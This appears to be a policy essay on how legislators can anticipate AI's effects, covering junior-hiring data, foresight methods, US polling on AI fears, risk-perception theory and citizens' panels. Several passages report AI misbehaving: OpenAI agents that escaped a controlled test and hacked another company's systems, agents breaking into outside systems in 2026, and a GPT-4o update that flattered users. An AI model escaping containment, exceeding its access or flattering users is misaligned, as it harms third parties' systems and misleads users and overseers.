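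The 19% figure compares young workers' employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and is not the share of jobs that AI destroyed. After November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a gap of 19%. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Employers also seem to have created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them.

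In a summary of the paper *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same three economists decline to say that AI caused the gap. Some of their evidence supports that explanation. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and when they control for interest rates and remote work, and the declines are in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

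Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Managers may be reluctant to take on beginners whom they would have to train over video calls. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examines 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When Lambert and Schindler estimated the effects separately, a difference of two standard deviations in exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they estimated the two together, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI shrank sharply, often to a level they could not distinguish from zero.

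The effects of remote work and AI are difficult to separate because jobs done at a computer tend to be exposed to both. Jointly estimating the effects of two variables with correlation r multiplies the standard error of each estimate by roughly 1/√(1 − r²), which is 2.3 when r is 0.9. That alone would make the AI estimate less certain without pulling it towards zero, so the shrinkage is evidence against AI as the cause. But if economists can measure remote work more accurately than firms' use of AI, a joint estimate will attribute part of AI's effect to remote work. The University of Warwick's announcement of the study, *New research shows that remote work, not AI*, includes a call for much more detailed data on which workplaces use AI.

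Data on individual firms have not settled the matter so far. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) followed 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms and found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 firms by Ramp and Revelio Labs, which found that entry-level employment grew by 12% in the two years after adoption at the firms that invested most in AI. Part of the conflict may come from how the researchers identified adopters. Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for job advertisements seeking people to integrate AI, whereas the other study used spending on AI, and fast-growing firms have money for both software and recruits.

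*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American college graduates. This does not contradict the 19% gap, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café is employed, and the payroll data would show one fewer programmer. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that put recent graduates' unemployment at 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026 and their underemployment at 42%. Job advertisements provide some evidence against AI as the cause, since *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?* (Audoly, Guerin and Topa, 2026) found little sign of a distinct fall in demand for workers in exposed occupations.

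Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine that they needed extra capacity, and described the work to some as standardised and to others as complex. When the work was complex, managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. They also expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners more than their hiring of experienced staff over the next two years. These are intentions and expectations, so they show that the mechanism is plausible but not that it explains the American data.

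The remedy depends on the cause. If remote work is to blame, employers can bring beginners into the office and train them, but they might still not need those beginners if the cause is AI.

A large effect at one stage of work can mostly disappear by the end, as a study of software development shows. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases of finished software by 30%. Many more new apps appeared in the app stores, without a matching rise in downloads. The 180% includes autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves and which the researchers left out of the figure for releases. Without those agents, coding activity rose by 140%, which is a fairer comparison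 with the 30% rise in releases.

Even so, simple arithmetic can account for such a difference. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the work on a release and AI makes it 2.4 times as fast. The release then takes 0.6 + 0.4/2.4, or about 77%, of the original time, so the team can release about 30% more. People still have to review and test the code, as Demirer and his colleagues stress. A legislator who had only the coding figures would have expected a far larger change in the industry.

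### Ways of searching

A search method's hit rate can mean either the share of its warnings that came true or the share of important effects that it warned about. A legislator needs the second, but can't calculate it while some effects remain undiscovered. She can estimate it roughly by commissioning two independent searches. Suppose team A lists 20 plausible effects, team B lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. B found half of A's effects. If B also found half of all effects, the total is 30. The teams found 25 between them, so they missed five. Software engineers have estimated undetected bugs this way. This estimate of missed effects is probably too low, because teams that read the same literature overlook the same things.

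**Horizon scanning** starts from weak signals, such as odd research results, patents and stories from practitioners, which a panel scores for novelty and importance. The panel can catch effects that a few specialists know about and policymakers do not. It misses effects that have left no trace yet, and its members may vote down ideas that sound silly. Sutherland and colleagues scan for new issues in nature conservation every year. In *Ten Years On* (2019), they reviewed their first list of 15 issues. Some, including microplastic pollution, had become prominent, while others had hardly developed. These results are encouraging for the issues they listed, but the review does not cover issues they missed.

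In **scenario exercises**, officials work through a detailed story about a future they would have to respond to. These exercises are good at exposing confusion over who does what. In 2019, American officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion, and discovered that agencies did not know who was in charge and that supplies would run short. Covid-19 arrived before they had fixed either problem. Their weakness is that participants prepare for the story they are given. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its planners had concentrated on influenza. Paz recommends computer simulations of how firms would react to a rule. These can produce patterns the modeller did not expect, but only from the kinds of behaviour she thought to include.

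**Staged release** gives a model to a few users before everyone else. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in four sizes between February and November 2019 and reported no strong evidence of misuse, so it is unclear whether the caution was needed. Staged release can catch problems that are common and appear quickly. At the rate of emotional attachment that OpenAI later estimated, a trial with 10,000 users would include about 15 attached people, but a company would notice them only if it was looking for attachment. The flattering version of GPT-4o passed a small trial because OpenAI was checking whether users liked it, and people like flattery. A small release also misses effects that appear only when many people use a model, such as schools rewriting their exams, which they would not do if only 1% of pupils had a chatbot.

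**Incident databases** collect reports of things that have gone wrong. The public AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, relies largely on the press. Researchers can use it to spot the same failure at several companies, but reporters and users have to notice a failure first. When Li and colleagues surveyed 960 Americans, most recognised failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but many were unaware of failures earlier in development, such as in how developers collected data. Li and colleagues also left AI's demand for resources out of their scenarios because it rarely shows up in a single incident with a user. A slow fall in hiring rarely shows up that way either.

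Medicine has had reporting systems for much longer than AI has, yet *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) found a median under-reporting rate of 94% across 37 studies. Legal duties to report AI incidents became a more pressing issue after AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026. Such duties could improve on that rate for AI, but only for the kinds of incident that the law defines.

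**Monitoring after release** requires a steady supply of data on how people use a system and what happens to them. It is the only one of these methods that can follow slow, cumulative effects, and Brynjolfsson and his co-authors now plan to update their main results every month. It misses anything nobody chose to record, and it may not reveal the cause of an effect, as the dispute over young workers shows. The best evidence for monitoring again comes from medicine. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that American regulators had approved after clinical trials. For 32% of them, a safety problem led to a withdrawal or a new warning, typically 4.2 years after approval. Monitoring therefore catches many problems that careful testing misses, but an AI developer would have replaced its model several times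 in 4.2 years.

### Preparing for what no search finds

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that when people cannot predict dangers, they should devote less to anticipating them and more to resilience, the ability to recover from whatever happens. For this, a government needs spare capacity, such as trained staff it can reassign and uncommitted money, and the ability to reverse decisions. For example, a hospital that keeps and rehearses its paper procedures can switch off a faulty AI system, whatever the fault.

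Reversing a decision may be technically easy and still go badly if people have grown attached to the result. When OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, it withdrew the update within days, and few people objected. But when it replaced GPT-4o altogether in August 2025, many users had become attached to the model, and so many protested that the company quickly restored it for paying customers.

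Spare capacity costs money every year and looks like waste until someone needs it. California began building a reserve of mobile hospitals and ventilators in 2006 and stopped paying for their upkeep in 2011, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California Once Had Mobile Hospitals and a Ventilator Stockpile* (2020). The cut saved at most $5.8 million a year, and the state was short of both when Covid-19 arrived. Still, a legislature cannot afford every proposed reserve, and it has no way to rank them by how likely they are to be needed if nobody has identified the dangers they would protect against.

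A government can favour measures that would help with many known dangers, on the assumption that they will also help with some unknown ones. Unemployment insurance looks like a good candidate, because a government can pay it without first establishing whether someone lost her job to AI, remote work or a recession. But in the United States a claimant generally needs a record of recent earnings. If the main effect of AI is that firms hire fewer beginners, many of the people it harms will never have had a job that would qualify them. Congress could extend the payments to first-time jobseekers, but that would cost more and could mean paying many people whom AI has not affected.

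## What the public fears and what those fears are evidence of

Legislators deciding which dangers to prepare for hear from voters as well as specialists, and in 2026 most American voters were uneasy about AI. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, and that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults a similar question between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% answered "too quickly" and 8% "too slowly". About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority.

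In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). But in a September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, and in the median country 34% of adults were more concerned than excited. The share was about half in the United States, Italy and Greece but 16% in South Korea. People in all these countries can use much the same chatbots, so the technology alone cannot explain the difference. Trust in government may be part of the explanation. In Greece, 22% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 89%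 in India, where far fewer people were worried.

People also judge AI's effect on society more harshly than its effect on themselves. In a poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, conducted between 9 and 13 October, 57% called AI bad for society, while 50% called it good for them personally (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026, republished by The Pulse of NH). These answers are compatible, just as a driver can like her car and still think the city has too much traffic.

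### How the question shapes the answer

The 57% in the October poll may not reflect a sharp rise from the 39% with a negative view in two polls earlier that year, because the pollsters asked different questions and offered different answer choices. The 39% figures come from a Reuters/Ipsos poll, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026).

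| Poll and source | Sample in 2026 | Question | Negative | Positive | Mixed, unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (Gottfried and colleagues) | 5,119 adults, February | AI's impact on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 44% |
| Annenberg (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 1,320 citizens, June–July | AI's impact on the US over 10 years | 39% | 18% | 43% |
| Reuters/Ipsos (The Straits Times) | 1,277 adults, September | AI's current impact on society | 39% | 11% | 50% |
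| ABC/Post/Ipsos (ABC News) | 2,545 adults, October | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% | 42% | 1% |

In the October poll nearly everyone took a side, whereas Pew's respondents could say that AI's effects would be equally good and bad, or that they were not sure. If opinion stayed the same after February and the two questions measured the same thing, forcing a choice added 17 points to the negative side and 26 to the positive. On those assumptions, people in the middle lean slightly towards AI, even though the October poll had the most alarming headline. The comparison is rough because Pew asked about the next 20 years and the October poll did not.

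Answers about extinction depend even more on wording. In the October poll, 33% saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction. A month earlier, Politico had offered 2,064 adults a graded scale. Of these, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). An editor could truthfully put 17%, 37% or 63% in the headline, depending on which answers were counted. The answers also can't be read as probabilities, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may well call that high, given what is at stake.

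Many respondents know little about the subject, and people will give opinions on things they have never heard of. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third took a position on it. But most Americans have some experience with AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 67% of 1,330 citizens surveyed in the spring had used it at least a few times in the past month. People who use AI more seem more optimistic about it. In the summer, 54% of non-users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. But people who are already optimistic may use AI more. Adults under 30 use chatbots more than older adults do, yet they are more likely to call AI bad for society.

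Poll respondents can call for caution without giving anything up. When pollsters state a price, support can change quickly. Politico found that 37% of Americans would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12% if it added $50, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said that slowing AI development would be a good thing. That figure would be more informative if the question had named a trade-off, such as a later cure for a disease.

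Some polls come from organisations that want a particular answer. In December 2025, Demand Progress, which campaigns against a federal ban on state AI laws, published a poll in which 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to fight such a ban (Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*). A legislator should ask to see the full questionnaire, because earlier questions can influence answers to later ones. A poll can still be accurate when its sponsor has an interest in the result. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports a 2023 poll commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Pollsters with no such agenda later found majorities on the same side.

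Poll results also depend on how the pollster recruits respondents. Ipsos recruits the panel used for the October poll by drawing postal addresses at random, and gives a device and internet access to households that need them, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). Other online panels accept anyone who signs up, and some members answer carelessly to get the reward. In a test Pew described in 2024, 12% of under-30s on such a panel claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Careless answers inflate the totals for extreme options most, because few people choose those options sincerely.

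Polls are most reliable for measuring change, provided the question stays the same. Between spring and summer, the share of Annenberg's respondents who expected AI to harm the country fell from 42% to 39%. Each survey has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, which gives the change between them a margin of about 5 points, so the 3-point fall may be due to chance. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% over the same months, a change far too large to be due to chance.

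### Dread and unfamiliarity

Even a perfect poll would not explain why people fear some dangers more than others. In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while a group of risk experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the League members estimated that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an ordinary year than anything else on the list.

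Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) explains why the public and experts judge risks differently. People scored each hazard on many qualities, such as whether exposure was voluntary and whether the harm was delayed. Qualities that tended to go together formed two main groups. **Dread** is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who bears it. **Unfamiliarity** is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe and poorly understood. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings mostly followed annual deaths.

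Advanced AI has nearly all of these qualities. In a March 2026 Fox News poll, 52% of registered voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Given Slovic's findings, we would expect such concern whether or not the danger is real, so it is weak evidence of the danger. But his findings do not show that the fear is irrational. Counting deaths per year is a sensible way to compare the risks of ladders and lawnmowers, but it is almost no help in judging the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

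Slovic also noticed that an accident can alarm people far more than its damage seems to justify, because they treat it as a signal. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody directly, yet it convinced many Americans that the operators did not understand their own reactor. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems without either company noticing at first. The damage was limited, but people could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had less control over its models than they had assumed.

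The theory helps to explain why Americans fear some hazards more than others, such as AI more than bicycles, but it explains much less about why one person fears AI and another does not. Lennart Sjöberg argued in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) that Slovic's qualities account for only about a fifth of the variation in how individuals rate a risk.

### Should experts correct the public's fears?

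The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that governments should not simply follow public fear, because strong emotion makes people neglect probabilities. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 if the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 if it was 99%. When the threat was a $20 fine, the answers were $1 and $18. Sunstein adds that precautions carry their own risks. Slowing AI down to prevent one harm, for example, may also delay a useful medicine. He wants experts to estimate the risks and officials to compare costs and benefits, so that the law reflects people's values but not their factual mistakes. But he accepts extra caution about catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

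Dan Kahan, Slovic and two co-authors replied in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that many of these supposed mistakes express a view of how society should work. People who dislike inequality readily believe that industry is dangerous, while people who prize free markets tend to doubt it. In a survey of 1,800 Americans, such outlooks predicted beliefs about environmental risk better than sex, race, income, education or political ideology. If Kahan and his colleagues are right, a government that lets experts correct these fears also overrules moral and political positions, and the experts have outlooks of their own. Sunstein answered in *Misfearing* (2006) that people's values may explain why they believe a chemical causes cancer but do not affect whether it does.

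Sunstein's approach works well on AI's environmental effects. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* reports a 2026 poll in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about these effects, but only about three in ten felt that way about meat production. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization attributes about 12% of human-caused greenhouse gas emissions to livestock. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that electricity for all data centres, including those that do not run AI, caused about 0.5% of emissions from burning fuel. Experts can usefully point this out, though data centres are growing fast and one of them may still strain a town's water supply. But a retired woman quoted in the article on the poll objected that decisions about data centres "are being made for the company, not for the community", and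 emissions figures are not relevant to that objection.

Kahan and his colleagues do better at explaining whom people trust. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026 the figures were 61% and 74%, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, and many respondents were evidently judging who was in charge. Fear of AI itself may be starting to follow party lines too. In March, Republicans were more worried than the average voter that AI would take control of humans. In October, after President Trump had called warnings about AI a hoax, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction. These were different questions put to different samples, so the change is only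 suggestive. The parties still largely agree that AI is moving too fast, a view held by 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats.

Neither side's theory settles how to respond to the risk of extinction. Sunstein's method depends on an expert estimate, and the experts disagree widely. The Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, far above the superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100. An official's choice of experts would therefore largely determine the estimate. Kahan and his colleagues can explain why people side with one expert or another, but they can't show which expert is right.

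### Where the public and the experts differ

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, most of them in August 2024, and asked both groups many of the same questions. It found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, while 39% of the experts and 64% of the public expected it to reduce the number of jobs. These results don't show how accurately either group forecasts, and Pew chose its experts from speakers and authors at AI conferences, who might be expected to think well of their own field.

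The experts were not more hopeful than the public on every question. For example, 62% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. More than half of the experts also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, so the public's distrust on that point can hardly be due to ignorance.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 AI practitioners with 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. Among the public, 90% opposed letting companies train models on copyrighted work without explicit consent, and 4% were in favour. Among practitioners, 64% were opposed and 31% in favour. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists and social media, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is wide. Knowing more about how training works does not make practitioners better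 judges of whether a novelist should be asked first, and as Loakman and Lin point out, many of them have a financial interest in the answer.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, concludes that resistance to AI depends on ethical beliefs and relationships with institutions as well as on knowledge. This supports the view that more information would not persuade the public to accept AI. People tend to support AI that helps a doctor make a diagnosis and to resist AI that threatens their civil liberties.

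### Four things a fear can contain

A public fear about AI may combine a factual prediction, harm people have already experienced, a value they hold or a refusal to consent, and distrust of those in charge. Each of these gives a government a different reason to act.

A third of Americans see a high risk of extinction from AI. Their concern gives the government good reason to investigate the risk and publish what it finds, but it does not show that the risk is high. How far the government should then restrict AI depends on the evidence and on the downsides of caution.

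People who have suffered harm may know something the experts do not. If a fraudster clones a woman's voice and uses it to empty her father's bank account, the police can act whether or not the wider public is worried about voice cloning. A few dozen similar reports could justify an inquiry or a new rule for banks. Victims are usually reliable about what happened to them but less reliable about the cause.

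When a fear expresses a value, research cannot refute it. No experiment could prove that an author should not mind a company using her book without asking. A legislature may protect such values without proof of measurable damage, as it does with privacy. It should be more careful when a majority objects to what other adults do with their own time. About 4% of Americans use chatbots for companionship, and distaste among the other 96% would not be enough to justify a ban.

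Public distrust of AI companies is a reason to change who checks their safety. If people do not believe a company's safety report, a longer report from the same company will not help, but an inspector whom the company cannot hire or fire might. Giving the job to a government ministry may not be enough, since about half of Americans trust neither major political party to handle AI, according to ABC News.

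### Job loss

The fear of losing work to AI can contain all four. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, made a prediction when he told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). He added that he could do nothing to control what was coming, which is closer to a complaint that nobody has asked him.

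Pew Research Center reports that 71% of Americans in June 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University, 70% thought AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of those in work worried that it would make their own job obsolete, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). These beliefs could both be right, because if AI eliminated one job in five, there would be far fewer jobs but most workers would keep theirs. Since economists still disagree about whether AI has reduced junior hiring, the public's expectation of job losses justifies paying for better data and preparing support for people who lose work, but it does not by itself justify a ban on automation.

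None of these figures measures how many people have already lost work. A translator whose agency now pays her only to correct a machine's output has first-hand evidence, and a labour ministry can collect such cases by adding questions to its regular surveys. Since 2025, New York State has asked employers to say on their mass-layoff notices whether automation was a cause, although employers have little reason to disclose it. The government can help the translator find new work straight away, but before it taxes or restricts AI because of cases like hers, it should check that she lost the work because of AI rather than a fall in demand for translation.

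Some people would object to replacing workers even if the machines were better. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% wanted a human involved in reading their medical scans even when told that AI could outperform people. Some of them may have doubted the claim, but others probably wanted a person to answer for the result. A legislature may act on that wish by reserving certain decisions for people, provided it is open about the cost. If a hospital system kept 10,000 jobs that it could automate, each costing $60,000 a year, it would spend $600 million a year on them. Voters who knew that figure might still be willing to pay it, or might change their minds as they did about data centres.

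Distrust makes the fear harder to calm. In a May CBS News poll, large majorities believed that AI companies were promoting the technology to gain power and to replace human workers. A driver who believes this will not be reassured by a company's promise that his job is safe unless he can enforce it. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that requires studios to tell a writer when material they give her was produced by AI. If a studio breaks the rule, the writers' union can take it to arbitration, so the writer does not have to trust the studio.

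## How public views can be brought into decisions

American screenwriters had a union that could negotiate an enforceable contract addressing their worries about AI. Most people have no organisation like that, so their views have to reach the government by one of the routes below.

| Route | Who takes part | What they are told | What comes out | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Citizens who vote | Whatever campaigns and the media offer | A choice of representatives on all issues at once | The winners, at the next election |
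| Lobbying | Groups with money or members | What they already know | Draft wording and pressure | Usually nobody in public |
| Consultation | Anyone who hears of it and replies | A government document | Comments | The department that asked |
| Opinion poll | A sample, ideally random | Little beyond the question | Percentages | Nobody |
| Citizens' assembly | Typically 40 to 150 people picked by lot | Briefings and expert testimony over several days | Joint recommendations | Whoever promised a reply |
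| Deliberative poll | A random sample, often of several hundred | A balanced briefing, experts and small-group discussion | Each person's answers before and after | Whoever promised a reply |
| Public seat on an oversight body | One or a few lay members | The body's own papers | Advice or a vote on each case | The institution it oversees |

Legislators learn little from elections about what voters want on AI, because a voter who favors strict testing may still choose a candidate who opposes it if they agree on taxes or abortion. Lobbyists, by contrast, can influence individual clauses. After Colorado passed a law on AI and discrimination in 2024, a state task force looked for amendments, but its members split into a public-interest bloc and an industry bloc that agreed on little, according to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report*. The public had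 chosen neither bloc, though both could say they had its interests at heart. Kiowa County Press reports that in August 2025 the technology industry rejected a compromise, and legislators postponed the law instead.

Consultations are open to everyone, so they are easy to flood with fake comments. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 8.5 million from a campaign funded by the broadband industry. AI makes convincing fakes easier to produce, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that the case for AI-assisted consultation fails if officials cannot trust that the comments reflect real people's views. AI also helps officials read the comments. Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about land use, a volume that the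 Carnegie Endowment thinks a city government could not have handled before.

Some pollsters now give respondents arguments for and against a policy before asking about it. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a survey that did this for 79 economic policies. CSAIP, which also develops policies, does not automatically endorse the most popular ones, because they may not work best.

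Seats on oversight bodies often go to organisations. The British government's Responsible AI Advisory Panel, whose role is to advise, brings together people from the public sector, industry, academia and civil society, according to its chair (Tennison, 2026, *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*). American committees that review medical experiments have more power, because they can stop a study. Each must include at least one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution, though the scientists can outvote the lay members.

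### Consulting late: GM Nation

Britain held a large public debate on genetically modified (GM) crops in 2003, after years of dispute. Shops had started selling GM tomato paste in 1996, and by 1999 supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand food. The government provided £500,000 for the debate, called GM Nation, and an independent board ran it for six weeks that summer. People held about 675 meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of those who replied said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

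Nick Pidgeon and colleagues put similar questions to a representative sample and reported in *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (2005) that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. The open debate had mostly attracted people who had already made up their minds, but it was at least partly right about the direction of opinion. The board had also recruited 77 people with no strong involvement in the issue, and they too became more doubtful about GM crops as they learned more.

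The debate was also poorly timed. In October, three months after it closed, scientists published the results of large farm trials on how GM crops affected wildlife. In March 2004 the government rejected a general ban and approved one GM maize in principle, which its maker then abandoned. Ministers had promised to respond to the debate but not to follow it, and had never said what result would change their policy.

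### Panels and deliberative polls on AI

Belgium avoided relying on a self-selected crowd for its 2024 citizens' panel on AI by sending out invitations. It sent 16,200, and 1,070 people, or about 7%, agreed to take part, according to FPS Foreign Affairs, the Belgian foreign ministry. The organisers picked 60 of them to reflect the population by gender, age, occupation, language and other traits. This does not correct for the fact that people who care about AI or trust the government were probably more willing to accept. The 60 met for three weekends, heard from experts and approved nine messages almost unanimously, but that result does not show how much any of them had changed their views.

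The panel had little chance to influence the EU's AI Act. The Innovation in Politics Institute (2024) notes that it met to discuss a general vision for AI, not a particular law. The European Parliament passed the Act between the panel's first and second weekends, and the member states gave final approval four days before the panel presented its results. According to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), the panel wanted the law to class deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) as "high risk", but the Act mainly requires people to label them. Belgium's prime minister said that politicians would take the message into account, but this did not oblige anyone to respond to each of the panel's nine points.

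Other panels have reached similar conclusions. Davies (2024), in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, writes that many of the Belgian panel's messages matched those of the UK People's Panel on AI, which brought together 11 people in November 2023. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that in November 2025 an assembly of 40 randomly selected people in French-speaking Switzerland also asked for meaningful human control. This agreement makes it less likely that one set of organisers shaped the conclusions, although the panels may have heard similar experts.

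A deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, can measure whether people change their minds. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one on Colorado's AI law, held in October 2025 with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The researchers also surveyed control groups of 273 and 67 people who did not deliberate. If opinion is evenly divided, the difference between the two national groups must exceed about 9 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. For Colorado the threshold is about 18 points, so a legislator there could detect only a very large effect. Comparing the same people's answers before and after deliberation requires a smaller sample, but without a control group, news events might explain any change.

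Colorado replaced its AI law in 2026, but the poll probably had little to do with it. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes a bill that a working group negotiated under pressure from a presidential executive order and a federal lawsuit.

In Stanford's next exercise, in November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents, systems that plan and act for their users. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part in the forum. It also drew on the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, in which more than a thousand people had given their views on such agents, according to the project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *People Shaping AI* reports that the forum's participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but became more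 open to it during deliberation if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls public consultation an important step but contains no commitment to require such approval.

An event at Harvard in March 2026 shows how opinions can shift in an audience that was not randomly recruited. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same survey before and after. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates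 and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

The audience had chosen to hear a talk with an alarming title, and its average answer before the talk was already far above the 16% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. There was no control group, and some people may have felt they should agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares accept that the results are weak evidence of how other audiences would respond.

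### What the public can decide and what experts must estimate

The newcomers at Harvard changed their probability estimates by 12 points on average in about an hour, without seeing any new measurement of AI. A government should not take its probabilities from a process like that. Choosing participants at random would not solve the problem, because 60 ordinary people have no special knowledge of how often a model will escape its developer's control. But they have as good a claim as any expert to say which harms are unacceptable. They can also say whether a company should have to show that a model is safe, or the government should have to show that it is dangerous.

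Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* that the EU leaves risk assessment largely to companies, which have no legal duty to consult the people affected. Assessors estimate how likely and severe a harm is, but someone also has to decide how much risk to accept in return for the benefits. A company that sells the system has an interest in accepting more.

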